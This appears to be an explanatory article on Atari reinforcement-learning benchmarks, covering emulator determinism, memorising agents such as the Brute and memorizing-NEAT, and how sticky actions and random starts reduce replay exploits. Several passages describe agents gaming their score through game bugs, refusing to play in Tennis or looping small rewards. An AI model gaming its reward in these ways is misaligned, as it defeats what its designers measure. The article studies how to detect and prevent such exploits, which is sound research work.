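# Sticky actions and Go-Explore's robustification: does noise remove exploits from Atari agents?

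## Why a memorised list of button presses can win an Atari game

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers often test their methods on games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, because the games are varied, people find them challenging, and the score readily measures how well an agent plays. But the software that runs the games responds identically whenever it receives the same inputs. An agent can therefore earn a high score by repeating a list of button presses that worked before, without using the picture on the screen.

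Researchers have responded mainly by adding noise, or small random disturbances, to the agent's actions. The best-known form is sticky actions, in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Whether this noise removes unwanted ways of scoring depends on how the games work and on what counts as an exploit.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

Most of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), presented in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) as a platform for evaluating general-purpose agents. The ALE is built around Stella, an emulator that reproduces the console's hardware on a modern computer, and it interferes very little with the game. According to *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021), it sends the agent's joystick input to Stella, reads the screen,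 and reads the score and the number of remaining lives from two fixed places in the console's memory. It treats almost everything else as a black box.

A game runs at 60 frames per second. On each frame the agent can submit one of 18 actions, which cover the joystick directions, the fire button, combinations of the two, and doing nothing. An episode is one complete play, which begins when the ALE resets the game to its starting state and ends at a natural stopping point, often the loss of the last life. The reward on each step is the change in the score, so the rewards of an episode add up to the final score.

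Most agents choose an action only once every few frames. With a frame skip of 4, the most common setting, the ALE holds each action for four frames before the agent picks again. Each decision then lasts about a fifteenth of a second, which *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), a paper proposing a Sonic benchmark, considers ample for playing Sonic well. Frame skip also complicates how experiments are reported. *Go-Explore* (2019) distinguishes "game frames", which the emulator produces, from "training frames", which the agent sees and acts on. There are usually four game frames for each training frame.

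Holding an action saves computing time but reduces precision. In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) trained agents on six games at several frame-skip settings and found that the importance of precision varies from game to game. Their agents did best at Seaquest, a submarine game, when they skipped 180 frames, which meant choosing an action once every three seconds. Low frame skips worked best in Pong and Breakout, where the player must move a paddle to meet a ball, and a Breakout agent that skipped 180 frames never scored a point.

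A winning list takes little space to store but is hard to find. Five minutes of play at a frame skip of 4 comes to only 4,500 decisions. But with 18 actions on each of 60 frames, a single second of play allows 18⁶⁰ different sequences, or roughly 10⁷⁵. A frame skip of 4 cuts that to 18¹⁵, which is still about 7 × 10¹⁸. That is too many to try, so an agent that memorises still needs some method of search. Once it finds a good sequence, the ALE guarantees that replaying it will earn the same score.

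### Where the console's randomness came from

Many Atari games feel unpredictable to players. In Adventure, a bat steals objects and hides them around the game world, and in River Raid, the enemies' movements are hard to anticipate. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains how programmers achieved this effect on a machine with no built-in source of randomness.

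The usual tool was a linear feedback shift register, a short routine that turns one number into the next by a fixed rule. The results look random, but the same starting number, or seed, always produces the same sequence. *step 10*, part of a programming tutorial on the AtariAge forum, gives a version that stores its number in a single byte. Each call halves the number and drops any remainder. If there was a remainder, the routine then flips a fixed set of bits in the result. Starting from 1, it produces 180, 90, 45, 162, 81 and 156, and the sequence repeats after 255 values.

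Programmers had to write the seed into the cartridge, so without a workaround, every game would have started from the same number. They solved this by running the routine once per frame, including during the title and end screens, so the number kept changing until the player pressed start. In the example above, a player who starts after three steps begins with 45, and one who starts a sixtieth of a second later begins with 162. Hardly anyone can time a press that finely, so in practice each game began from a different number.

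The player remained the source of unpredictability after the title screen. The tutorial advises programmers to keep calling the routine at a regular rate during play, so that the time a player takes to reach the next object also affects the numbers. Other games used the player's actions directly.

A program can press start on the same frame in every episode and make every later move on the same frame as well. The game's random-number routine then produces the same numbers, and the bat in Adventure steals the same objects. Hobbyists had worked this out long before the ALE existed. When Random Terrain (2003) asked in the forum thread *games that include randomness* which Atari games contain randomness, another poster objected to the inclusion of Adventure. He argued that a player who could make exactly the same moves again would get exactly the same game.

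The ALE did, however, once contain a little true randomness. The tutorial's routine takes its first value from a timer in the console, whose contents the programmer cannot know in advance, and some commercial games also seeded themselves from the state of the machine. According to Giacobbe and Kroening, the emulator Stella fills the console's memory at random at power-on, using a seed from the computer's clock. The announcement of *The Arcade Learning Environment: Version 0.7* states that this affected 20% of supported games, "to varying degrees", and that the emulator has been fully deterministic since that release. The randomness does not seem to have protected the games much. Before the fix, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the dynamics were deterministic in almost all games, and that agents had already reached state-of-the-art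 scores by memorising sequences of actions.

The deterministic games are still in wide use. The ALE's current documentation, in the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, warns that an agent can reach state-of-the-art performance while completely ignoring the screen. It lists two standard versions of each game, one with sticky actions on by default and one with neither sticky actions nor frame skip, and describes the second as the most popular.

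### Acting with and without looking

In control engineering, an open-loop agent follows a fixed list of actions regardless of what happens, while a closed-loop agent chooses each action based on what it currently observes.

An invented game with a single obstacle shows the difference between open-loop and closed-loop agents. A figure runs along a platform while an enemy walks towards it. They meet at about frame 100, and any jump that begins between frames 85 and 95 carries the figure over the enemy and earns 100 points. The open-loop agent follows a memorised list of button presses, which makes the figure run until frame 90, jump and keep running. The closed-loop agent jumps when the gap between the figure and the enemy on the screen shrinks to a certain width. In a deterministic game, both agents score 100 points in every episode, so their scores can't be used to tell them apart.

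Now suppose the enemy starts later, so that the two meet at about frame 130, half a second later than before. The agent must now jump between frames 115 and 125. The open-loop agent still jumps on frame 90, lands too early and runs into the enemy. The closed-loop agent waits 30 frames longer, because the gap takes that much longer to close, and scores as before.

A delay of only three frames would have harmed neither agent, since frame 90 would still fall within the period when a jump works. A list can therefore still work after a small delay, but it cannot correct for it. If a long game has fifty enemies and each one adds a small delay, the list drifts steadily further from the moments when its jumps would work.

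Without such disturbances, an agent gains nothing by looking. Write sₜ for the complete state of the console at frame t and aₜ for the action on that frame. A deterministic game follows a fixed rule f, so that

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

In a deterministic game that always starts from the same state s₀, the list of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … determines every later state and the final score. A closed-loop agent chooses its actions by watching the game, but replaying a record of those actions produces the same states and the same score. A memorised list can therefore match any score that even the best closed-loop agent can reach. This is why Machado and colleagues say that the deterministic ALE does not effectively separate agents with robust closed-loop behaviour from brittle ones that memorise. They add that memorising is unlikely to succeed elsewhere, because in most problems of interest it is difficult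 or impossible to reproduce an exact sequence of events.

In practice, the difference between the two kinds of control is one of degree. Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that frame skip is partial open-loop control, since the agent does not respond to anything that happens between its decisions. An agent that replays a list ignores the screen for the whole episode, while an agent with a frame skip of 4 ignores it for less than a fifteenth of a second at a time.

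### Replay exploits and bug exploits

People use "exploit" to mean two different things. A replay exploit is a high score that depends on the emulator repeating itself exactly. A bug exploit is a high score that comes from a fault in the game or the emulator, whether or not it needs exact repetition.

The open-loop agent in the invented game has a replay exploit but no bug exploit. It jumps over the enemy and earns points as the designer intended. Its only flaw is that it would fail if the enemy came at a different time.

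An agent can exploit a bug without replaying a memorised list of button presses. Suppose a programming mistake makes the game award 100 points for every frame the figure stays on the enemy's head after landing there. A closed-loop agent could learn to watch the enemy, steer onto its head and stay there, earning 6,000 points a second. The agent would still find the enemy if it set out early or late, so this behaviour is as robust as the jump the designer intended, and it scores far more.

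The two can also occur together. Suppose the fault appears only when the jump begins on exactly frame 90, because a counter in the console's memory, never shown on screen, is at zero on that frame. A memorised list would trigger the fault in every episode, but a delay of a single frame would lose the extra points. Real games have faults of this type. Machado and colleagues cite Q\*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid, where an agent can exploit bugs with a "perfectly timed sequence of actions".

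Some other ways of scoring look suspicious but fit neither definition. Braylan and colleagues mention strategies in Bowling, Beam Rider and two other games that rely on superhuman reflexes, and suggest that a large frame skip can prevent them. Such a strategy may still obey every rule of the game and respond to the screen at every step. Bellemare and colleagues describe agents in Tennis and Double Dunk that refuse to play, presumably because an agent that never plays a point cannot lose one. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximise its score by looping through small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the main goal. The problem in these last two cases is using the score to measure good play, since the game works as its programmers built it and the agent needs no exact repetition.

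Noise affects some of these cases much more than others. The ALE doesn't change the emulator's internals, so researchers generally add randomness to the agent's actions by delaying, repeating or replacing button presses. This disrupts anything that needs exact repetition or single-frame timing, including legitimate manoeuvres, whether or not the programmer made a mistake. In the invented game, a little noise would defeat the frame-90 trick but barely disturb the agent on the enemy's head.

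Training under noise could make matters worse by selecting exploits that work reliably instead of removing exploits altogether. An agent that learns from reward comes to favour the behaviour that earns the most on average, and exploiting a fault that works nearly every time earns more than exploiting one that works once in twenty attempts. This problem is greatest for Go-Explore, an algorithm that first searches for high-scoring sequences in the deterministic game and only then trains an agent to reach similar scores under noise. In that second stage, the agent practises any fault that the search found.

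## Two agents that memorise: memorizing-NEAT and the Brute

The most direct studies of memorisation used agents known to depend on it. Hausknecht and Stone took an agent evolved in deterministic games and measured how it performed under three kinds of noise. Machado and colleagues compared the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had designed to exploit determinism, with two ordinary learning agents.

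### Evolving an agent that memorises

The first agent came from a large experiment in neuroevolution, a method that improves neural networks by selection and mutation. Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014), in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, used several algorithms to evolve a separate network for each of 61 games. One of these algorithms, NEAT (Neuro-Evolution of Augmenting Topologies), starts from simple networks. Mutation can add nodes and connections as well as change the strength of existing connections. For each game, evolution ran for 150 generations of 100 networks. Each network played one episode of at most 50,000 frames (just under 14 minutes), and its score was its fitness.

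A network would have scored the same in every episode, so one episode was enough to measure its score exactly. But evolution therefore never tested a network in slightly different circumstances, and a network whose success depended on a lucky sequence of events ranked as high as one that could have coped with a change.

Most of these networks received a description of the screen at every step, so they did not follow a fixed list of actions. They could still memorise, because each network always responded to the same input with the same action, and in a deterministic game the screens of a successful episode repeat in the same order. The network only had to link the right action to each of those screens.

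To test how well a network could play from memory alone, Hausknecht and colleagues replaced the screen with a grid of random numbers in some runs. The sequence was the same in every episode, so a network could use it as a clock, but it carried no information about the game. These networks scored far higher than random play and about as well as published agents trained with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning method. NEAT scored significantly higher when it received the positions of the objects on the screen, which the researchers took as a sign that its networks could learn general concepts as well as sequences of moves.

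Hausknecht and Stone reused one of the evolved agents in 2015 and called it memorizing-NEAT. They compared it with randomized-NEAT, which had evolved on the same games under epsilon-greedy noise. This noise replaces the chosen action with a random one at probability ε, here 0.005. If it applies on every frame, a random action comes up about 18 times per minute. Randomized-NEAT scored lower than memorizing-NEAT in deterministic games but tolerated noise better.

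Hausknecht and Stone do not specify whether memorizing-NEAT received objects, pixels or random numbers as input. Machado and colleagues later added to the confusion by describing both agents as products of HyperNEAT, a related algorithm. So it is unclear whether memorizing-NEAT never received any information from the screen, or received it and came to rely on the same screens recurring.

### Three kinds of noise on 61 games

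Hausknecht and Stone wanted noise that would lower the scores of memorizing-NEAT without lowering those of randomized-NEAT. Noise that hurts both agents equally makes the games harder but does not help distinguish the agents.

Scores in different Atari games are on very different scales, so the researchers converted each one to a z-score:

z = (score − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the results for that game. If the results for a game average 400 with a standard deviation of 100, a score of 250 becomes −1.5. For each agent and noise setting, Hausknecht and Stone then drew a box plot of the z-scores from all 61 games. The plots show whether an agent's results fell overall, but not how many points it lost in any particular game.

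The first kind of noise was a random delay of 0 to 499 "do nothing" actions at the start of the episode. At one action per frame, the longest delay is just over eight seconds. The delay changed memorizing-NEAT's score in every game except Pitfall, where the agent scored zero with or without it. But it also badly hurt randomized-NEAT, and Hausknecht and Stone concluded that it may be too harsh.

Opening delays may be better than that conclusion suggests. Randomized-NEAT evolved with random actions scattered through its episodes, and Hausknecht and Stone do not mention any variation in its starting state. A delay of several seconds therefore probably put it in situations that evolution had not prepared it for. An agent trained with random delays might have coped much better.

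The second kind of noise, epsilon-greedy, drastically reduced memorizing-NEAT's scores even at ε = 0.005. The chance that 600 frames, or ten seconds, pass without a random action is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%, so nearly every episode soon departs from the one that the agent had learned. Earlier researchers had used an ε of 0.05, ten times as high. Hausknecht and Stone suggested that researchers could lower it to let agents score more.

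In the third kind of noise, the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action for an extra frame. This lowered memorizing-NEAT's scores as effectively as random actions did but had very little effect on randomized-NEAT, so it came closest to what the researchers wanted.

They do not explain why repetition was less disruptive, but one likely reason is that the agent chose the repeated action a moment earlier. If a figure is running to the right, one more frame of running moves it slightly further than intended, whereas a random action might make it turn round or jump off a ledge. An agent that responds to the screen can usually correct a slight overshoot more easily than a random action, but one that depends on exact repetition may not recover from either.

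Randomized-NEAT's training cannot easily account for this result. The agent had evolved under random actions, yet it coped better with repeated ones.

The evidence is too thin to support a precise ranking. Each box plot is based on a single evaluation of the 61 games, and Hausknecht and Stone report no statistical tests. They also normalised the scores separately for each figure, so the z-scores for repeated actions are not on the same scale as those for random actions. The broad pattern is probably still reliable, since it covers so many games.

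Repetition also has no effect on an agent that only ever presses one button, as Hausknecht and Stone point out in a footnote. In Freeway, where the player must cross a busy road, evolution quickly produced networks that always moved up, and only later refined them to avoid cars.

Adding noise inside the ALE also posed a practical difficulty. The ALE could replace the agent's action or insert another one after it, and could either report the change to the agent or hide it. Reporting the change would complicate the software, while hiding it might deprive the agent of important information. For epsilon-greedy noise, Hausknecht and Stone thought it least bad to agree on a standard ε and let researchers apply it themselves. Hausknecht later worked with Machado and others on sticky actions, which built action repetition into the ALE.

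All three methods interfere with the agent or its starting position, and Hausknecht and Stone accepted that noise imposed from outside the game would always reduce a learning agent's performance somewhat. They suggested that two-player games might eventually be a better solution, because the other player would make the game unpredictable.

### How the Brute works

Bellemare and colleagues briefly introduced the Brute in a 2015 extended abstract of their ALE paper, and Machado and colleagues later described it in full. It depends on the ALE always starting a game from the same state. Its designers also assumed that most Atari games reward pursuing a larger goal and that individual actions usually matter little.

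Most learning agents try to recognise similar situations, so that what they learn on one screen helps them on another. The Brute does not. It treats the entire history of the episode so far as its current state:

hₜ = a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ, oₜ,

where each a is an action and each o is what the agent observed afterwards, including the reward. In a deterministic game, the observations follow from the actions, so this history amounts to the list of button presses since the start.

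The Brute stores its histories in a tree. The root is the start of the episode, and each branch is an action that leads to a longer history. For every history it has visited, the Brute records which actions it tried, where each one led and how much reward it earned. It needs to try each action only once from a given history, because the result will always be the same.

After each episode, the Brute works backwards from the last action to the first and updates the value of every action along the way. Machado and colleagues set the algorithm to count later rewards in full, so in a deterministic game the rule is

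q̂(h, a) = r(h, a) + maxᵦ q̂(h′, b).

Here r(h, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a after history h, and h′ is the longer history that results. The last term is the value of the best known action b after h′, or zero if the episode has ended. An untried action has a value of minus infinity, so the Brute ignores it when finding the best one.

A game with three left-or-right decisions illustrates the method. In the first episode, the agent has no data yet, so it chooses at random and goes left, left, right. The second action earns 10 points and the others earn nothing. Working backwards, the Brute gives the third action a value of 0, the second a value of 10 + 0 = 10, and the first a value of 0 + 10 = 10.

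In the second episode, the agent goes left again, since that is worth 10 and it has never tried right. For the second action, a rare random choice sends it right instead of left. It has never been here before, so it picks the third action at random too, goes left and earns 30 points. The second and third actions now each have a value of 30. The first move left now leads to a choice between 10 and 30, so the Brute raises that move's value to 30.

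In the third episode, the agent randomly goes right at the start and immediately earns 20 points. It then goes left twice and earns nothing.

| Episode | Actions | Rewards | Value of starting left | Value of starting right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left, right | 0, 10, 0 | 10 | untried |
| 2 | left, right, left | 0, 0, 30 | 30 | untried |
| 3 | right, left, left | 20, 0, 0 | 30 | 20 |

From then on, the agent replays left, right, left for 30 points unless it makes another random choice. Suppose that right, right, right would have earned 70 points, split as 20, 0 and 50. The value of 20 for starting right is then far too low, but it is still a correct lower bound because the agent can earn at least that much by starting right. The agent can raise this value only by exploring further.

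That exploration could take a long time. The agent would need a random choice to send it right at each of the first two decisions, because otherwise it would repeat the left move it has already tried. It would then need to go right at the third decision, which is unfamiliar. If the agent chooses randomly 1% of the time at each familiar decision, and random choices go right half the time, the chance of all three moves in one episode is 0.005 × 0.005 × 0.5, or 1 in 80,000.

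### Replaying the best path and leaving it

Machado and colleagues deliberately kept the Brute's exploration narrow. The more often the agent has visited a history, the less likely it is to choose a random action there, so it tends to follow the early part of its best sequence and look for improvements further on.

They give two versions of the rule, with n as the number of visits. In their description of the algorithm, the probability of a random choice is 0.05/log(n + 1), capped at 1. In their list of experimental settings, it is 0.005/log(n + 2). With natural logarithms, after 1,000 visits to each history along the path, the first rule produces a random choice about once every 138 decisions, or about every 12 seconds at the frame skip of 5 used in the experiments. The second produces one about every two minutes, which would let the agent replay much longer sequences before leaving them.

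Under either rule, once a random choice takes the agent to a new history, it has not tried any of the actions there. It therefore picks one at random, reaches another new history and picks at random again. Each attempt to improve on the best sequence replays part of it and then takes random actions until the game ends. The Brute adopts the new sequence as its best if the random ending earns more than the old one.

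### Deterministic scores on five games

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two agents that use the screen. DQN (Deep Q-Network) is a neural network that learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, based on the four most recent frames it has observed. The other agent combines Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST, a set of hand-designed features that describe the relative positions of coloured blobs on the screen.

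Each agent played for 50 million frames, more than nine days of game time, with no noise from the environment. Episodes lasted at most five minutes. Machado and colleagues repeated the experiment 24 times for the Brute and Sarsa(λ) but only five times for DQN, which took more computation to run. The scores below are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, with standard deviations between runs in brackets.

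| Game | DQN | Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST | The Brute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 673 (18) | 723 (86) | 1,432 (226) |
| Asterix | 3,501 (420) | 4,173 (872) | 6,909 (1,018) |
| Seaquest | 1,397 (215) | 1,340 (245) | 621 (192) |
| Beam Rider | 4,687 (704) | 2,098 (508) | 1,132 (178) |
| Freeway | 32.2 (0.1) | 32.1 (0.4) | 1.1 (0.4) |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, less than half as much in Seaquest and about a quarter as much in Beam Rider. It hardly scored in Freeway. Its wins depended on determinism, and with sticky actions it fell behind both learning agents in all five games.

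The Brute's best sequences probably scored higher than these figures. All three agents were still learning during the last 100 episodes, so the Brute's average includes episodes in which it left its best path and finished with random play.

The Brute's earlier results were more impressive. According to Machado and colleagues, the 2015 abstract reported that it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. They note that the evaluation protocol was different but do not say how.

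The learning agents had also improved in the meantime. Hausknecht and colleagues reprint the best scores from an earlier set of Sarsa(λ) agents: 987 in Asterix, 929 in Beam Rider, 19.1 in Freeway, 665 in Seaquest and 250 in Space Invaders. The Brute's scores in the table above are higher in three of these five games and close in Seaquest. The comparison is rough because the conditions differed, but it suggests that part of the Brute's early success came from weak competition.

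### Where memory wins and where it fails without noise

The Brute's search works best when random play scores points often. Hausknecht and colleagues found that an agent pressing random buttons averaged 315 points in Asterix and 157 in Space Invaders. When the Brute departs from its best sequence in one of these games and plays randomly, it has a reasonable chance of scoring a few extra points. It can then keep the new ending and build on it in later episodes.

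But frequent rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because random play also scored 415 points in Beam Rider and 114 in Seaquest, where the Brute did poorly. In those games the learning agents may have benefited more from applying what they had learned to new situations. An agent that learns to aim at one enemy can use the same skill on the next, whereas the Brute has to discover every hit separately. Machado and colleagues did not test this explanation.

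Freeway shows the weakness most clearly. The player scores a point only by crossing the whole road, and a collision with a car pushes the player back. Hausknecht and colleagues explain that random play is unlikely to include enough upward moves to complete a crossing, and their random agent scored zero. Until the Brute completes a crossing, every sequence in its tree scores zero, so it does not favour those that almost succeeded. Even after the first crossing, it must find the second by the same random method. It averaged about one crossing per episode.

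A memorising agent can do well at Freeway. One of the NEAT networks that received only random numbers as input scored 30 in the deterministic version of the game, almost as much as DQN in Machado and colleagues' experiment. The network could not see the cars, so it must have relied on the timing of its moves.

The difference comes from how the two methods search. The Brute changes one action in a sequence and then plays at random. Evolution changes the network that produces every action, so a single mutation can make the player move up throughout the episode. Moving up already earns points, and later mutations can improve the timing.

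Evolution also failed to find some high-scoring lists of button presses when the networks had no information about the game. In Pong, where the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, the NEAT networks with random input averaged −16, while those that received the positions of the objects averaged 15.2. In Breakout the averages were 5 and 43.6. High-scoring lists did exist for both games, since a recording of the better networks' button presses would have earned the same scores.

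## Sticky actions: the rule, the arithmetic and the test

Hausknecht and Stone tried three kinds of noise and found that repeating the agent's last action worked best. It disrupted an agent that had memorised its games but barely affected one that had evolved under noise. Machado and colleagues developed this idea into sticky actions, built them into the ALE and recommended them as the standard for training and testing.

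### The rule

The ALE makes a new random draw on every frame. With a fixed probability ς, called the stickiness, it repeats the action that it carried out on the previous frame. Otherwise it carries out the action that the agent has just chosen. If the agent chooses a on frame t, the action Aₜ that reaches the game is

Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, or Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς.

The usual stickiness is 0.25. The repeated action is the last one the game received, which may differ from the last one the agent chose. Suppose a figure is running right and the agent chooses to jump, but the previous action repeats and the figure runs right for another frame. If the agent then chooses left, the figure will either keep running right or turn left, but it won't jump.

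Machado and colleagues had three aims in designing the rule. They wanted the noise to depend on as little of the past as possible, and sticky actions depend only on the last action carried out and a random draw. They also wanted to avoid making the games harder, so agents that did not rely on determinism should score as well as before. Finally, they wanted to leave the Stella emulator unchanged, and sticky actions do so because they affect only which button presses the ALE sends to Stella.

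An agent with a frame skip of 4 chooses one action for four frames, but the ALE still makes a separate draw on each frame. Once the ALE executes the new action, that action also becomes the previous action, so later draws have no effect until the agent chooses a different one.

For example, suppose the agent is running right, chooses to jump on frames 1 to 4, and chooses to run right again from frame 5. On frame 1 the draw makes the game repeat the previous action, so the figure keeps running. The game receives the jump on frame 2, and then on frames 3 and 4 whatever the draws. If the draw on frame 5 causes another repeat, the game receives the jump for one more frame. The jump input then lasts four frames, as the agent intended, but starts and ends one frame late.

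### How late a button press arrives

Suppose an agent switches to a new action and keeps choosing it. The old action lasts for exactly k extra frames if k draws in a row favour repetition and the next one does not. Since the draws are independent, the probability of this is

P(k) = ςᵏ(1 − ς).

At a stickiness of 0.25, most presses arrive on time and long delays are rare.

| Extra frames of the old action | Probability |
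|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 18.8% |
| 2 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 or more | 0.4% |

The mean delay is ς/(1 − ς) = 0.25/0.75, or a third of a frame, which is about 6 milliseconds.

In the preprint of the paper, Machado and colleagues give the probability as (1 − ς)ᵏς, which swaps ς and 1 − ς. At a stickiness of 0.25, this would delay three presses in four and make the mean delay three frames, which contradicts their own definition of the rule. The 2018 journal version has the correct formula.

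According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the ALE's documentation, 0.25 was the highest stickiness at which human testers could detect no delay in the controls. The page credits this finding to Machado and colleagues.

A stickiness of 0.25 also changes fewer than a quarter of an agent's actions, because repeating the previous action has no effect when the agent chose that action again. Even if an agent with a frame skip of 4 chose a different action at every decision, the executed action would differ from its choice on only about one frame in twelve.

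The same stickiness can disrupt an agent much more if it chooses an action on every frame than if it uses a frame skip. When an agent presses a button for a single frame, the press has a 25% chance of never reaching the game. With a frame skip of 4, the press is lost only if the game repeats the previous action on all four frames, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening.

### What the delays do to a memorised list

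When an agent plays from a fixed list of actions, each change of action has a 75% chance of taking effect on time, so a list with m changes has a 0.75ᵐ chance of running exactly on time. That is about 6% for 10 changes and about 6 in 10 million for 50.

Five minutes of play contains 4,500 decisions. If the action changes at only one in ten of them, the list has 450 changes, and the chance of an exact replay is less than 1 in 10⁵⁶.

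Only changes of action count, which is why noise of this kind does not expose an agent that simply keeps moving up in Freeway.

The calculation also assumes that every press must take effect on the right frame. Many lists still work when some presses are late, so their scores may fall more slowly than 0.75ᵐ.

The agent sends each later action on schedule even when a press takes effect late, but the effects on the game can build up. Suppose a list moves a figure along a platform in fifty separate taps to the right, each four frames long. A tap loses some movement if it starts late and gains some if it stops late. The loss and gain cancel exactly for about 60% of taps, and the average error is close to zero, but the remaining errors accumulate like the steps of a random walk. After fifty taps, the standard deviation of the figure's position is nearly seven frames of movement.

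### The Brute, DQN and Sarsa(λ) with sticky actions

Machado and colleagues tested the method by repeating their experiment on five games with a stickiness of 0.25. They used the same three agents and trained them for as long as before. The table gives each score without noise, then with sticky actions.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
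| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix, 90% in Space Invaders and 87% in Seaquest. In all five games, its remaining score was close to that of Hausknecht and colleagues' agent, which pressed random buttons. The two agents were not tested under identical conditions, but the Brute seems to have learned almost nothing useful under noise.

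This is probably because the Brute stores a separate entry for each history. A late press usually changes the picture, which creates a history the Brute has never visited, where it can only choose at random. Machado and colleagues had adapted the algorithm to estimate how often each action leads to each outcome, but these estimates are useful only if the same histories recur, and after a few dozen noisy actions they rarely do.

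With sticky actions, DQN lost 11% of its score in Asterix and no more than 3% in any other game. Even the Asterix loss, 378 points, is within DQN's usual variation during training. When Machado and colleagues continued training it with sticky actions, its average score in Asterix fell by 556 points, from 3,423 after 100 million frames to 2,867 after 200 million.

Sarsa(λ) was somewhat more sensitive, losing 18% of its score in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. With 24 runs in each condition, these differences are about four and seven times their standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Either sticky actions made these two games harder, contrary to the designers' second aim, or Sarsa(λ) had been relying partly on determinism. The experiment does not show which. Machado and colleagues' conclusion that only the Brute's score fell substantially is still reasonable, given how much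 more it lost.

They also trained DQN and Sarsa(λ) on 60 games with sticky actions and compared the results with published scores. They saw lower performance in only three games: Breakout, Gopher and Pong. Braylan and colleagues found that agents needed to make frequent decisions in Breakout and Pong, which are both paddle games, so it makes sense that small delays would matter there. However, earlier researchers used different test procedures, so this comparison is less reliable than the one on five games.

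Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) found a stronger effect in *Dopamine*, a paper presenting a software package for reinforcement learning research. They compared DQN with Rainbow, a later agent that combines several improvements to DQN. Sticky actions typically reduced the agents' scores, although Rainbow seemed to do better with them in Space Invaders. Rainbow remained ahead of DQN with and without the noise, so sticky actions can lower scores noticeably without changing which of two learning agents looks better.

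### What the test leaves open

Machado and colleagues trained and scored each agent under the same conditions. Their result therefore shows that the Brute cannot learn much with sticky actions, but not how a list memorised in the deterministic game would score if noise were added afterwards. Hausknecht and Stone's experiment is closer to that case, because they evolved memorizing-NEAT without noise and added it only during testing. Its scores fell too, which fits the calculation for a fixed list.

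The test provides much less evidence about bugs, because a total score does not distinguish points earned as the designers intended from points earned through a bug. If DQN had found a bug that worked reliably in one of the five games, its score would have held up under sticky actions, and it would have looked like a robust player.

Even a fault that requires exact timing may survive sticky actions. If a closed-loop agent can see when to press a button, and only one press has to take effect on exactly the right frame, it still succeeds 75% of the time. With two exact presses, the success rate is 56%, and with ten it is about 6%. The noise can therefore ruin a long memorised sequence but leave a short, valuable trick worth attempting.

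### Starting from different positions

Another way to discourage memorisation is to vary how an episode begins. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) explains that in the original DQN work, each episode started with a random number of "do nothing" actions, or no-ops, between 0 and 30. Most implementations still use a maximum of 30.

Random no-ops produce at most 31 starting states. A list of actions that works from one may fail from the others, so the method prevents what Machado and colleagues call the simplest form of open-loop control. But once the no-ops end, the game is as deterministic as before.

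Each starting state therefore has its own winning list of actions. An agent that can identify its starting state from the first few screens can play the rest of the episode from memory. The Brute can do this because its histories include observations. It has to find up to 31 lists instead of one, and it gets about 1/31 of the practice on each. Machado and colleagues cite the continued success of Brute-like methods as one of the drawbacks of random no-ops.

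Agents can still exploit timing-dependent bugs under no-ops for the same reason. If a precise sequence of presses triggers a fault from a particular starting state, it will do so every time the game starts there. No-ops are less intrusive than sticky actions because the agent keeps full control over its actions, but that control also lets it repeat the sequence exactly.

The effect of no-ops also varies between games. The Farama Foundation lists eight games, including Breakout, Bowling and Tennis, that do not begin until the player presses a button. Until then, the screen stays the same, so waiting does not visibly change the agent's situation. A hidden counter might still advance, as it does in games that run their random-number routine on the title screen.

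Machado and colleagues say that no-ops have no effect in Freeway. This is hard to reconcile with Hausknecht and Stone's finding that opening delays changed memorizing-NEAT's score in every game except Pitfall. Those delays lasted up to 499 actions rather than 30, which may explain some of the difference.

Human starts provide more variety by beginning each episode from one of a set of positions recorded during a person's play. The agent may have to continue from halfway through a level or with different enemies on the screen. Machado and colleagues credit this method with testing agents in very different situations, but the game is still deterministic after the start, so Brute-like methods can still learn a separate list of actions for each position.

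Someone also has to choose the starting positions, which may introduce bias, and scores from different positions are not directly comparable. In Pong, for example, an agent can score 21 points in a full game but not if it starts late in the game.

### Adding noise during play

Noise throughout the episode makes exact repetition much harder. Epsilon-greedy noise is easy to add because many learning agents already choose some actions at random to explore. But in Q\*bert, a single random move in the wrong direction can send the character off the pyramid and lose a life.

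Sticky actions only repeat an action the game has recently received. A repeat can still be dangerous if the character is hopping towards an edge, but the agent can prepare for it. Machado and colleagues use this situation to distinguish sticky actions from random delays.

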